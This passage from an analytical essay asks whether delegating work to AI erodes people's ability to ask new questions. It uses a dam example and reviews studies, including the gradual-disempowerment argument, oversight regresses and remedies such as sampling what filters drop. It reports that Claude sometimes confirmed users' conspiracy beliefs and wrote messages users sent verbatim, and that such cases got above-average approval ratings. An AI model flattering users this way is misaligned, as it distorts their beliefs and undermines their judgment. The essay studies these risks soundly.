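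Some researchers fear that nominal oversight could spread through a whole society. Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) call their version gradual disempowerment, in contrast to a sudden seizure of power by AI systems. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, and Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, both summarize the argument, which has roughly these steps:

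1. AI systems become better than people at more and more of the work that runs the economy, culture and the state.
2. Organizations therefore replace people with AI systems, including in making decisions.
3. People influence these parts of society largely by taking part in them, so their influence declines as they become less central.
4. The parts are connected, so a loss of influence in one makes losses in the others more likely.
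5. People do not correct the drift in time, and eventually they cannot.

The conclusion is that institutions slowly stop serving human interests, without anyone having decided that they should.

The loss of broad understanding could supply part of the fifth premise. People might fail to correct a drift while they still have the formal power to do so, because they don't think of the question that would reveal it. The loss also adds something to the third premise, because the officer keeps the job but loses influence over the dam.

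The dam example does not support the rest of the argument. The half page does not show that AI systems will outperform people generally or that organizations will replace people. A narrow view of the dam also does not make the AI system work against the town, which still gets good advice about the gates. The claim that people eventually cannot recover goes well beyond the evidence on fading knowledge. An authority that noticed the problem could train new officers, even if that took many years.

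Jedlička argues that scenarios like this one leave out social mechanisms. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback between parts of society, but in Jedlička's reading it only makes matters worse. People in the scenario hardly organize, resist or change their minds, although people have often done all three in response to new technology. Jedlička thinks a major social conflict over AI is more likely than a quiet decline, and that it could start before the technology has had much effect.

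The strength of this criticism depends on how much people have to understand before they resist. Jedlička mentions bank runs, in which customers withdraw their money because they believe a bank is failing, whether or not it is. Similarly, the town could turn against AI advice at the dam without knowing anything about seepage. That would count against the fifth premise, since people could resist without broad understanding. However, people with only a general distrust of the advice would not know to inspect the wall. The town might vote to scrap the half page, be satisfied with that, and leave the leak unrepaired.

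*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a mechanism in which AI systems direct attention to visible crises, so institutions keep moving money and analysts from prevention to emergencies. Eventually the institutions have nobody left who could plan for the long term or dispute the AI systems' recommendations. People still vote and officials still approve budgets, but the recommendations decide the outcome. At the reservoir, this would happen if the authority kept sending its dam engineer to deal with floods until nobody was inspecting the wall.

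Each step is plausible, but the evidence for the whole chain is a simulation. In it, human capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if institutions adopt the usual safeguards. These figures follow from the equations Sahoo chose, not from the history of any real institution. The proposal also does little to answer Jedlička, because its institutions respond to local incentives and never to public alarm about the process itself.

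### What 1.5 million conversations can show

Sharma and McCain, both at Anthropic, and two co-authors from outside the company looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude. They used software that groups and describes conversations without showing the researchers the raw text. They looked for conversations that could give a user false beliefs, those in which a user left moral judgments to Claude, and those in which a user handed over actions or decisions that depended on the user's own values.

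Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were higher when people discussed relationships, lifestyle or health. In some conversations Claude confirmed a user's belief in a conspiracy, and in others it wrote complete romantic messages that users apparently sent word for word. Some users later regretted these messages, writing things like "it wasn't me".

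In a separate set of conversations that users rated, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, but a change in which users left ratings could explain it. Users also gave those cases a thumbs-up more often than average, so approval ratings are a poor safeguard.

The study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript seldom shows what a person did afterwards. Each transcript also stood alone, so the study could not follow how one person's knowledge or questions changed over months. Sharma and colleagues deliberately defined disempowerment by what happens to people in a situation, not by what they can still do. By their definition, someone who has GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars has lost a skill but is not disempowered. Losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if the person needs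 it to see the world accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values.

An officer who has forgotten what normal seepage looks like might meet that condition, since the officer now wrongly believes the wall is sound. But the transcript would contain an accurate half page about the gates and perhaps the officer's thanks. Users who regretted a message could say so in a later conversation, whereas an officer who never thought of the wall would not know to complain.

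## Whether AI systems can raise the new questions instead

The AI system at the reservoir already receives the seepage readings. The authority could ask it to add a line to the half page each evening, naming anything worth investigating. The authority wouldn't have to think of the wall to ask for this. An officer who had never thought about seepage might then read that it had risen since spring, and could phone the engineer. Recognizing a good question takes less knowledge than coming up with one, so perhaps people can safely lose some of their broad understanding.

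This objection is much harder to dismiss than it was two years ago, since AI systems now produce hundreds of results on open mathematical problems. In biomedicine, *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) notes that several "AI scientists", which generate hypotheses and propose experiments, have produced findings that laboratories then confirmed, but that the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is "still often anecdotal". Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts to Ask the Questions* (2025) quotes a physicist who said of an experiment that a computer program had proposed, "I felt we could have come up with it as well", but acknowledged that they had not.

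The mathematical results are weaker evidence than they look, because people had already posed the problems. Cohen (2026), in *Can AI Prompt Us to Ask New Questions?*, made this point in February about earlier AI solutions, many of them to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Cohen, a historian, contrasts these problems with a question Benoît Mandelbrot asked in 1967, "How long is the coast of Britain?" There is no single answer, because a shorter ruler follows more of the inlets and gives a longer coast. Mandelbrot's work on the question led to fractal geometry. Cohen doubts that an AI system trained only on what people had written by 1966 would have been curious about that coast. This is a guess, and AI systems have improved a great deal since February.

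A new question changes nothing at the dam unless someone judges it worth pursuing and has the standing to reopen a matter the authority considers settled. There is much stronger evidence that AI systems can produce questions than that they can judge them or get anyone to act on them.

### Producing questions

*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers. OpenAI's summary of the study, which has the same title, reports that 68% of them used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. According to *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, scientists asked ChatGPT to propose a research question in about 23% of the messages about ideas. In 36% they asked it to refine an idea they already had, and in 35% they brought it a specific problem. So the scientists usually supplied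 the question, even though people who sign up for such a plan are probably keener on AI than most.

In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared AI hypotheses with human ones. They extracted the puzzle that each of 121,640 recent papers tried to solve and had 26 AI models propose hypotheses about these puzzles. More than 5,000 scientists then gave usable ratings of AI hypotheses about the puzzles in their own papers. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, produced hypotheses about as varied as the scientists' own, while models without this step tended to propose hypotheses similar to one another.

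Every model was much less likely than the scientists to propose that an expected effect is absent. Scientists do this in only 0.8% of papers, but in 90.6% of the cases where they did, no model did. Bao and colleagues suggest that training data contain few such claims because journals publish few negative findings. The scientists may also have had preliminary results that the models lacked, although the gap remained when the models got more background or could search the web.

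This weakness could matter at the reservoir, because an error in a model is often a relationship that no longer holds. For example, someone who doubts the old survey has to consider that a given lake level may no longer correspond to the same volume of water.

Bao and colleagues also gave the models a puzzle to start from, so they did not test whether a model would notice something odd by itself. In early 2025, Chiraag Gohel tested this informally for the post *Your AI Can't See Gorillas*, using the gorilla dataset that so many students had failed to plot. The chatbots missed the gorilla too, but they are now several generations old.

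A more systematic test has the same drawback. In *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents*, Knežević, Neshaei and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to work out a hidden equation, such as A + B/C, by setting the variables to any values they chose and seeing the result. Without guidance, the best of seven models found 24% of the 174 equations. When the models had no worked examples, only about 22% of their trials changed one variable at a time, the simplest way to isolate its effect. They also tended to commit early to a hypothesis and adjust it instead of starting again.

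Knežević and colleagues then told the agents to vary one thing at a time, imposed an order on their steps, and checked each hypothesis for them. Without worked examples, the agents now changed a single variable in about 92% of trials, and one model's success rate rose from 13% to 25%. All seven models date from 2023 or 2024 and worked without tools, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems.

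The effect of guidance may be more relevant to the reservoir, where the AI system is more likely to mention the seepage if the authority tells it to report anything unusual.

### Judging which questions matter

A system that searches several hundred measurements for anything unusual will probably find something every night. Scientists seem to have a similar problem. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with about 25% who said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments. For many of them, then, ideas are less scarce than the means to test them, so it is more important to choose well which ideas to test.

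Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the researchers recruited scientists for the survey through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study did not examine the quality of the hypotheses. Some of the backlog may therefore not deserve testing.

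An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose an AI system raises 200 questions a year about the dam, four of them important, and the authority has time to investigate ten. In the table, a judge's accuracy is how often they would prefer the important question when shown one important and one unimportant question. The figures assume that the judge's ratings of important questions and of unimportant questions each follow a bell curve, with the same spread.

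| How the authority picks ten questions | Important questions among the ten, on average |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.2 |
| Using a judge with 61% accuracy | 0.4 |
| Using a judge with 69% accuracy | 0.7 |
| Using a judge with 90% accuracy | 2.1 |

If the system raised 400 questions instead, eight of them important, the judge with 61% accuracy would find 0.46 important ones on average, up from 0.42. Doubling the number of questions therefore helps much less than improving the judge's accuracy.

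Bao and colleagues' results suggest that few AI models judge hypotheses well. When models compared two hypotheses directly, they agreed with the scientist's preference 53% to 61% of the time. When they scored hypotheses separately, they put nearly all of them in the upper middle of the scale, whereas scientists gave weak ones low scores. The models also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the scientists' own, in one case by 7.30 to 6.20 on a nine-point scale. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may judge better.

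But people do not set a very high standard for judging research. In data from 46 conferences, independent reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better only 61% of the time. Bao and colleagues trained a model on scientists' ratings, and it matched scientists' preferences about novelty in biology 69% of the time. These figures measure agreement with people's opinions, so they do not show how often people or AI systems pick the question that turns out to matter.

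Opinions about untested ideas can also be wrong. In an earlier study by Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto, specialists in language processing rated AI research ideas as more novel than ideas from human experts. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the three assigned ideas from both groups to 43 researchers, who each spent over 100 hours carrying them out. Reviewers' scores then fell more for the AI ideas than for the human ones, eliminating the AI ideas' lead. The study covers one field and an older AI model, but it suggests that people may have to pursue a question for some time before they can tell how good it is.

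### Reopening a settled matter

Suppose the AI system adds a note that its volume figures come from a thirty-year-old survey that may be wrong. A new survey costs money, and the authority's engineers approved the old one. The officer can forward the note to a manager. But if the manager asks why a survey of a lake would go out of date, an officer who doesn't know about silt can only forward the question to the AI system.

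There is little direct evidence on how institutions respond when an AI system questions something they have settled. In Bao and colleagues' study, more highly cited scientists were less willing to pursue AI hypotheses, even though they did not rate them as less novel, feasible or likely to be true. All the scientists knew the hypotheses came from AI, so the study can't show whether the highly cited ones would have been just as reluctant to pursue a colleague's hypotheses. If the reluctance is specific to AI, senior scientists who control budgets could decline to fund work on a good question because an AI system raised it.

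The authority could prevent this by requiring the engineer to investigate every question that the AI system marks as urgent. The questions would then get answers, but the engineer would spend the week on whatever the system ranked highest. Without broad understanding, nobody at the authority could make a good case that the ranking was wrong.

Zitnik proposes a different division of work for biomedicine. Scientists choose which experiments to pursue, while the AI system continually checks hypotheses against new results and records the hypothesis behind each result. A similar record at the reservoir could list every decision that depended on the old survey. This would make those decisions easier to reopen, though somebody would still have to decide whether to do so.

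### Whether AI narrows what people study

If people mostly pursue the questions that AI helps them answer, they may neglect others. Hao, Xu and colleagues examined this in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Nature, 2026). The Chinese business site 虎嗅网 summarizes the main figures in *AI for Science最难学会的，是换一个问题* (2026). In 41.3 million natural science papers, scientists who used AI published more, received more citations and led projects sooner, but AI use was associated with a 4.63% narrower range of topics across science and 22% less interaction between scientists. According to the abstract, which Cohen quotes, work with AI moves "towards areas richest in data". At the reservoir, this would favour questions about the gates, which produce a result every evening, over questions about the wall, which may never fail.

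The comparison is observational, and scientists in fields with plenty of data may have been the first to adopt AI. Much of the AI in these papers also predates chatbots. Bao and colleagues found signs of narrowing in a separate set of 39 million papers in medicine and social science. Research in medicine became less spread out after 2022, following a brief expansion. This analysis is also descriptive. Bao and colleagues point out that science could narrow even if AI models propose varied ideas, because scientists choose among the proposals. In their survey, scientists' willingness to pursue a hypothesis depended more on how likely they thought it was to be true than on how novel it was.

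Scientists report that AI encourages both ambitious and cautious research. *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (DeepTech深科技, 2026), a Chinese account of a survey by Codreanu and colleagues, reports that over 60% of respondents said AI had broadened their research or made it more ambitious. Nearly half said it pushed them towards safer, incremental projects, and fewer than 30% said it made them more willing to take on risky ones. They also reported spending about a fifth of the time they saved on harder problems at the frontier of their field. This supports the hope that people will use saved effort for larger questions, though the evidence is self-reported.

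Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett would treat such accounts with caution. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), they argue that AI tools can make scientists believe they understand more than they do. They describe three illusions:

- Scientists may think they understand a phenomenon in depth because an AI tool predicts or explains it well.
- They may think they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI tools can test.
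- They may think that an AI tool has no point of view, or that it represents all points of view.

Messeri and Crockett fear that scientists could produce more while understanding less. The second illusion they describe is closest to the officer's situation because it concerns questions that people leave out without noticing.

One reply is that the broadening is real. Codreanu told Gamble that AI can bring together research from different disciplines and so inspire a more ambitious agenda, even while individual scientists choose safer projects. Another reply is that scientists check AI output. Hall reports that 89% of those who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking the results. But checking answers doesn't show scientists which questions nobody has asked. Nor can we tell from the survey whether the broadening is real, because a scientist under the second illusion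 would also report a broader agenda.

One could also object that scientists have always depended on instruments with a limited view. Microscopes draw attention to small things, and biology has still progressed. But biologists use many other instruments too, so one group can find what another's methods miss. Messeri and Crockett's worry is stronger if most groups come to rely on similar AI tools for choosing their questions as well as answering them.

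### Who filters the questions

An AI system that finds 200 possible questions and shows the officer one of them is also a relevance filter. It may drop the question about the wall just as the first filter dropped the seepage readings. The authority could add a second system to check the dropped questions. But that system can't report them all without overwhelming the officer, so it also has to select, and the authority might want a third system to check that selection, a process that can continue indefinitely.

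People face the same regress. The dam engineer also decides what to mention, and no institution can have a checker for every checker. In practice this need not be a serious problem, because each check can catch some mistakes and the authority can stop adding checks when the remaining risk is small enough. But to know when the risk is small enough, the authority needs some way to find out about the last checker's mistakes.

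Some of an AI system's answers can be tested without another AI system to judge them. If it predicts tomorrow's lake level, the gauge will show whether it was right, and proof checkers do something similar in mathematics. Zitnik contrasts such cheap and immediate tests with those in biomedicine, which are slow, costly and only partly informative. But a theorem can pass a proof checker without being worth proving, and a gauge reading doesn't reveal that someone should have been looking at the wall.

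A second AI system can help break the regress if it works from the original measurements, looks beyond the gates, comes from a supplier with no reason to hide a leak, and makes different mistakes from the first system. Leading models often make the same mistakes. Bao and colleagues warn that when one AI model judges another with similar training, their agreement "may reflect shared priors instead of shared standards". For example, if both systems treat seepage as routine, neither will raise a question about it.

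When independent systems disagree, the officer at least learns that there is something to look into. Suppose one system ranks the wall first because a collapse could kill people, while another ranks summer water shortages first because they are far more likely. Both may have all the facts right and differ only in how much weight they give a rare disaster. A third system could break the tie, but only by applying its own weighting.

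Codreanu suggested to Gamble that AI could help scientists choose hypotheses by scoring them on feasibility, novelty and expected value. Gamble thinks the hard part is deciding what to optimize for. At the reservoir, somebody has to decide how much weight to give a small chance of collapse against a dry August. Someone who knew the dam only from the half page could set those weights without noticing that the score left out the wall.

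## Ways to keep people able to ask

Somebody at the authority still has to decide how much a small chance of collapse matters, so at least some people there need to be able to think of the wall. Keeping them able to do so always takes time or money. As a rough guide to what it might be worth, considering an inspection in the earlier cost example saved 8 on average, so a measure that made somebody 25 percentage points more likely to consider it would be worth 2. The measure might also help with questions that nobody has yet put in a table, but nobody can calculate what that is worth.

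### Showing the whole system

Ecological interface design, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen set out in 1992, starts from the system rather than from the list of operator tasks and requirements that designers often use to plan a display. Designers work out what a plant is for, which physical laws govern it and what each part contributes, and then draw these relationships on the screen. The approach is meant for events that nobody anticipated, because even a part that breaks unexpectedly will usually disturb some physical relationship.

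Inflow minus outflow at the reservoir has to equal the change in the amount of water stored. Suppose that one night, when the lake is low, the river gauges show a net gain of 1 million cubic metres, but the gain calculated from the lake's rise and the old survey is 1.2 million. A display with the two figures side by side would give the officer a reason to doubt one of them. It would also show the wall, with the seepage readings next to it. The display could therefore expose model errors and prompt unposed decisions. It would do little about the missing notice of scaffolding in the riverbed, because that notice is a document about a bridge, not a measurement of the dam.

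In an early test, *Supporting knowledge-based behavior through ecological interface design* (Vicente, 1991) compared two displays of a simulated system with two reservoirs. One showed the physical equipment, and the other also showed what the equipment was doing for the system as a whole. Experts and novices watched the system run normally, develop faults or behave randomly, then diagnosed what had happened and recalled the system's state. Vicente concluded that the fuller display supported problem solving better because it more closely matched an expert's mental model.

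The best test with professionals took place in a nuclear plant simulator. Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008), in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, recruited six licensed crews and gave them about seven hours of training. Each crew then worked through six scenarios. Plant procedures covered the problems in only three. The crews used ecological displays, computerized copies of the plant's original wall panels, or an improved version with some extra graphics. An expert scored the turbine operators' performance in the minutes before the first alarm and afterwards, using solutions prepared in advance.

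On average across all situations, the type of display made no detectable difference (P = 0.41). The ecological displays helped only before the first alarm in scenarios that no procedure covered. This pattern was unlikely to be due to chance (F(2, 9) = 6.08, P = 0.02) and accounted for 12% of the variation in scores, after adjustment for workload. Lau and colleagues had also expected an advantage after the alarm, but none appeared.

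This is encouraging for the reservoir, where the officer's difficulty is noticing a problem that hasn't set off an alarm. But the crucial comparison rests on six scores for each display. Two other publications from the same research programme measured how well operators knew what was happening in the plant. *Supporting situation awareness through ecological interface design* (2007) reports an advantage only where operators could not rely on procedures. Kwok (2007), in *Ecological Interface Design for Turbine Secondary Systems in a Nuclear Power Plant*, found that operators new to ecological displays did about as well as operators with traditional ones, and expected more training to help.

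The traditional displays used for comparison in these nuclear studies also showed a diagram of the plant, so none was as narrow as the half page. *Ecological Interface Design for Petrochemical Process Control* (Jamieson, 2007) is closer to the authority's choice. Professional operators finished trials faster and took fewer control actions with an ecological display than with their current screens. When Jamieson added information organized by task, the operators also diagnosed faults better and got higher scores. The authority might therefore do best to keep the half page and put a picture of the whole dam beside it.

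Somebody still has to decide what "the whole dam" includes. Lau and colleagues' ecological displays covered only the turbine side of the plant, and operators used the traditional screens for everything else. A reservoir display that covered only the water would leave out the wall, just as the half page does. However, listing the parts of a dam is probably easier than listing every decision anyone might need to make about it, since an engineer can walk around the dam and see them.

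### Pointing without answering

An AI system could instead tell the officer when to think harder, without recommending anything. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues tested this with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with master titles. In some games, an AI tool revealed the best move at some critical moments. In others, it only flagged such moments as important, and in the rest it gave no help.

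Players who were shown the best move tended to play it, but then made more mistakes and took longer over the moves that followed. A flag improved the immediate move less but led to stronger play afterwards. Both kinds of help were better than none. Expert players benefited over 70% as much from flags as from being shown the move, while weaker players benefited less from flags.

Poulidis and colleagues think that seeing the answer disrupts players' own thinking and makes them put in less effort. The advice may also have contributed, because a chess program recommends the move that is best if the player plays perfectly afterwards, which can lead to a position the player does not know how to handle. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) derives a different rule for an adviser who can step in only once, which is to recommend the move with the best expected result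 given how that player is likely to continue. If positions that players couldn't handle caused their later mistakes, this advice might prevent some of them. The stronger play after flags fits both explanations, because players who choose their own move are also more likely to understand the resulting position.

Placing "tonight is a difficult decision" above the usual half page would help the officer only if the officer could also see the measurements. Chess players who are told to look harder can already see the whole board, but the officer has only the half page. With the measurements, the flag could expose a model error, since the officer would have to work out an answer and might find that the old survey does not fit. It would not reliably expose a filter error, because the system that misfiled the scaffolding notice also decides which evenings to flag. It also would not make anyone think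 of the wall, because the flag is about the gates.

The main drawback of these methods is that they take time. Poulidis and colleagues recommend explicit instructions when speed matters more than reflection, as when a pilot has seconds to avoid another aircraft. The same would apply to an officer facing an approaching flood.

### Questions in place of explanations

An AI system can also phrase what it knows as a question. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, asked 204 people to judge whether statements on divisive social issues were logically valid. To invent an example, a statement might argue that crime fell after a town hired more police, so the police must have caused the fall. The system could explain that something else could have caused it, or ask the person whether anything else could have. People who got questions were better at detecting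 flawed statements than people who got no feedback or got explanations from a system that was always right. According to an MIT Media Lab project page, questions also made people keener to check other sources.

That experiment measured people's judgment while they had the AI system's help. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), the four-week fact-checking study mentioned earlier, tested their judgment without it. When people misjudged a news item, a chatbot tried to persuade them using facts from a web search. By the fourth week, their accuracy after these conversations had fallen by 15.3%, mainly because they got worse at spotting fakes. Their accuracy before each conversation did not change significantly, so the decline may reflect a short-lived effect of just having used the chatbot more than a lasting loss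 of skill.

MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?* reports that people did better on their own after conversations in which the chatbot asked focused questions and went through the reasoning step by step, and worse after conversations in which it simply supplied the answer. But the study did not assign people to one style or the other, so the chatbot may have asked more questions of people who were already reasoning well.

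Gousopoulos (2026) compared the approaches more directly in *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?*, a study in which 270 pupils considered how a community should respond to climate change. One group worked with an AI system that asked for evidence and raised objections but would not make the decision. A second group used printed questions and had a teacher's help, and a third had ordinary lessons. The AI group improved most, with a moderate-to-large advantage over the group with printed questions. Its lead was clearest in four areas, including thinking of alternatives and planning how to monitor the results.

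Thinking of alternatives is close to what the officer needs to do. However, Gousopoulos assigned whole classes to the groups, so differences between classes or teachers could explain part of the result. The AI system also had to have points of view available that pupils had missed in order to bring them up. If the reservoir's AI system treats seepage as routine, it will not bring up the wall.

A general question avoids this problem because nobody has to know the answer in advance. The authority could print "What could go wrong here that has nothing to do with the gates?" at the top of every half page. Gousopoulos attributes much of the pupils' improvement to the inquiry itself, so even a printed question may be worth trying. Printing it would cost almost nothing, though officers might stop reading it after a month.

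The computer scientist Tim Miller has proposed that AI systems should stop making recommendations and instead present the evidence for and against each option, including options the user suggests. For "hold", the officer might read that no rain is due before Thursday but that the lake is already high. This keeps the evidence against the favoured option in view, which could expose a model error. If the officer typed in "send an engineer", the system could search for relevant evidence and find the seepage readings. It would then have helped with an option its designers never listed, but only after the officer had thought of it. The earlier experiments in which people learned more from explanations without a recommendation give this idea some indirect support. Working this way would also slow the officer's decision every evening, even when the decision was easy.

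### Reading a sample of what the filter dropped

The authority could also have someone read a random sample of the items the filter left out. This is the most direct check on filter errors, and it could turn up the scaffolding notice or the seepage readings without anyone asking for them. It is less useful against a model error such as the old survey, which is an assumption inside the AI system rather than an item the filter left out.

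Let p be the share of dropped items that matter, r the chance that the reader recognizes an important item, and n the number of items read. The chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p × r)ⁿ

If 1% of the dropped items matter and the reader recognizes every one of them, reading 300 dropped items gives a 95% chance of finding at least one that matters. The chance falls quickly for a less knowledgeable reader.

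| Important items the reader recognizes | Chance of finding at least one among 300 | Items to read for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 95% | about 300 |
| Half | 78% | about 600 |
| One in five | 45% | about 1,500 |
| One in twenty | 14% | about 6,000 |

At a minute per item, the reader in the top row needs about five hours and the reader in the bottom row needs about a hundred. The remedy therefore depends on the understanding it is meant to protect. An officer who has forgotten what normal seepage looks like may read the crucial figure without recognizing that it matters.

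The authority also has to include each measurement's history in the sample. A single seepage reading would look harmless even to an engineer, because the warning is in the rise since spring. The sample will still usually miss very rare items. If only one dropped item in 10,000 matters, a reader who checks 300 and would recognize any important one has about a 3% chance of finding one.

Reading hundreds of harmless items is also dull. In the grading workshops run by Faas and colleagues, people preferred to look for errors by learning the AI system's strengths and weaknesses, and wanted to compare notes with other overseers. The authority could concentrate on types of document that the filter has misfiled before. That would find more errors per hour, but only of known kinds, so at least part of the sample should stay random.

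Choosing a reader who is better at recognizing important items saves more time than improving how the items are sampled. Someone who recognizes 90% of important items needs to read only 67 items to have the same 45% chance of spotting at least one as an officer who recognizes 20% and reads 300. The authority would do better to assign the dam engineer one hour of this work each month than to assign the officer five hours.

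### Fresh eyes

Outsiders know less, so they have more to check, which can help them find mistakes. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues examine this by comparing an insider with an outsider who makes the same mistake but is also unsure about something the insider correctly takes for granted.

Suppose the officer knows that the river gauge is accurate and wrongly trusts the old survey. A visiting engineer also trusts the survey but suspects that the gauge reads too low, and checks by comparing its figures with the rise in the lake over many nights. If the gauge always missed the same share of the water, the two would disagree by that share at every lake level. But they disagree only when the lake is low, because the silt lies at the bottom. A gauge with that fault cannot explain this, and neither can an accurate gauge combined with a correct survey, so the engineer now knows that something else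 is wrong. The officer had no doubts about the gauge and so never made the comparison.

In the general version, π is the insider's model and π′ is the extra possibility, which is also false. The outsider's model is a mixture of the two,

π″ = (1 − α)π + απ′

where α is the weight on the extra possibility, somewhere between 0 and 1. The result requires that someone who paid full attention would eventually rule out π′. Corollary 1 then states that any way of paying attention that lets the outsider's error survive would also let the insider's error survive, but not necessarily the other way round.

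The visitor's advantage depends on having a doubt that leads to the right data. A visitor who wondered only about the rain forecast might never compare the gauge with the lake, and doubting either the forecast or the gauge would not lead them to ask about the wall. Visitors are therefore most likely to catch model errors, and will catch unposed decisions and filter errors more by luck. They also need to see the original measurements, because the half page alone gives them little to check a doubt against.

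A devil's advocate can have the same effect as hiring an outsider. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues point out that the advocate can make insiders disprove a theory they already know is false, and that the insiders may discover in the process that their own theory is false too. An officer who had to prove to a sceptical colleague that the gauge was accurate would make the same comparison as the visitor. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues also cite a field experiment by Yang and colleagues (2022), in which entrepreneurs forecast their companies' revenue growth more accurately after being encouraged to state and test explicit hypotheses. The experiment supports testing assumptions, but it did not compare insiders with outsiders.

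The same reasoning applies to outsiders who evaluate AI companies. An evaluator who only receives answers to a list of questions is in much the same position as the officer, because somebody else has decided what is worth passing on. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company with much the same access as its employees, could follow up doubts that the list didn't cover. But a small team could not read everything a large company produces, and if its members used the company's own AI system to search and summarize documents, they would depend on another relevance filter. They might also come to share their hosts' assumptions. Rotating the evaluators would help with that, but it would remove people who have just learned where to look.

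### A few people who know the whole dam

The authority could give most officers the half page and pay a few people to maintain broad understanding, since not every officer has to be able to think of the wall. Those few could watch the whole-system display, read the dropped items and challenge the AI system's assumptions, so they could in principle catch all three kinds of failure.

The number of people needed depends on how likely each one is to notice a problem. If each has a 30% chance of noticing a given problem within a year, independently of the others, one person has a 70% chance of missing it. The chance that everyone misses it falls to 34% with three people (0.7³) and 4% with nine. But people who learned from the same teacher may share a blind spot. Suppose there is a 20% chance that their training left out the relevant subject, and that they would never think of it otherwise. Then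 hiring more of them cannot raise the chance of noticing the problem above 80%. In that case, someone from another dam or from the maintenance crew may add more than another graduate of the same course.

These people also have to learn the job and will eventually retire. In the earlier toy model, a new officer who works every case unaided reaches a knowledge level of 0.65 after ten years. If that level is enough, and careers last thirty years, each person is fully useful for twenty years. To have three such people at any time, the authority has to employ four or five and start training a new one about every seven years. The one or two still in training will appear unproductive to a manager looking for savings.

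The trainees need real cases to practise on. They could write down their own decision each evening before they open the half page, which would not delay the officer on duty. They also need someone to explain why a decision was wrong even though the gates did no harm. The officers who worked before the half page existed are the obvious teachers, but only until they retire. An authority that starts training people after that will have to borrow teachers from elsewhere or rely more on an AI system, whose assumptions the trainees are supposed to question.

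Even a well-trained specialist may have trouble getting colleagues to listen. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues expect that describing the correct model to people, even with supporting data, will often have little effect because people do not think they need to pay attention. They suggest choosing information that seems relevant to what people already believe. An engineer who tells the officers that seepage has risen since spring may be politely ignored, but might get further by telling them how high they can safely let the lake rise in the next storm, because that affects how they operate the gates.

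Teaching the officers a little about the dam would help. In the control-panel experiment, 19 minutes was enough for people to learn which parts depended on which, and an hour learning about the wall, the lake bed and the river might be enough for an officer to follow the engineer's concerns. The authority could also give the engineer a budget to order inspections without having to persuade anyone. In the cost example, an unnecessary inspection wastes only 2. Draining the lake for repairs would cost far more, and managers who may know the dam only from the half page would still have to agree to it.
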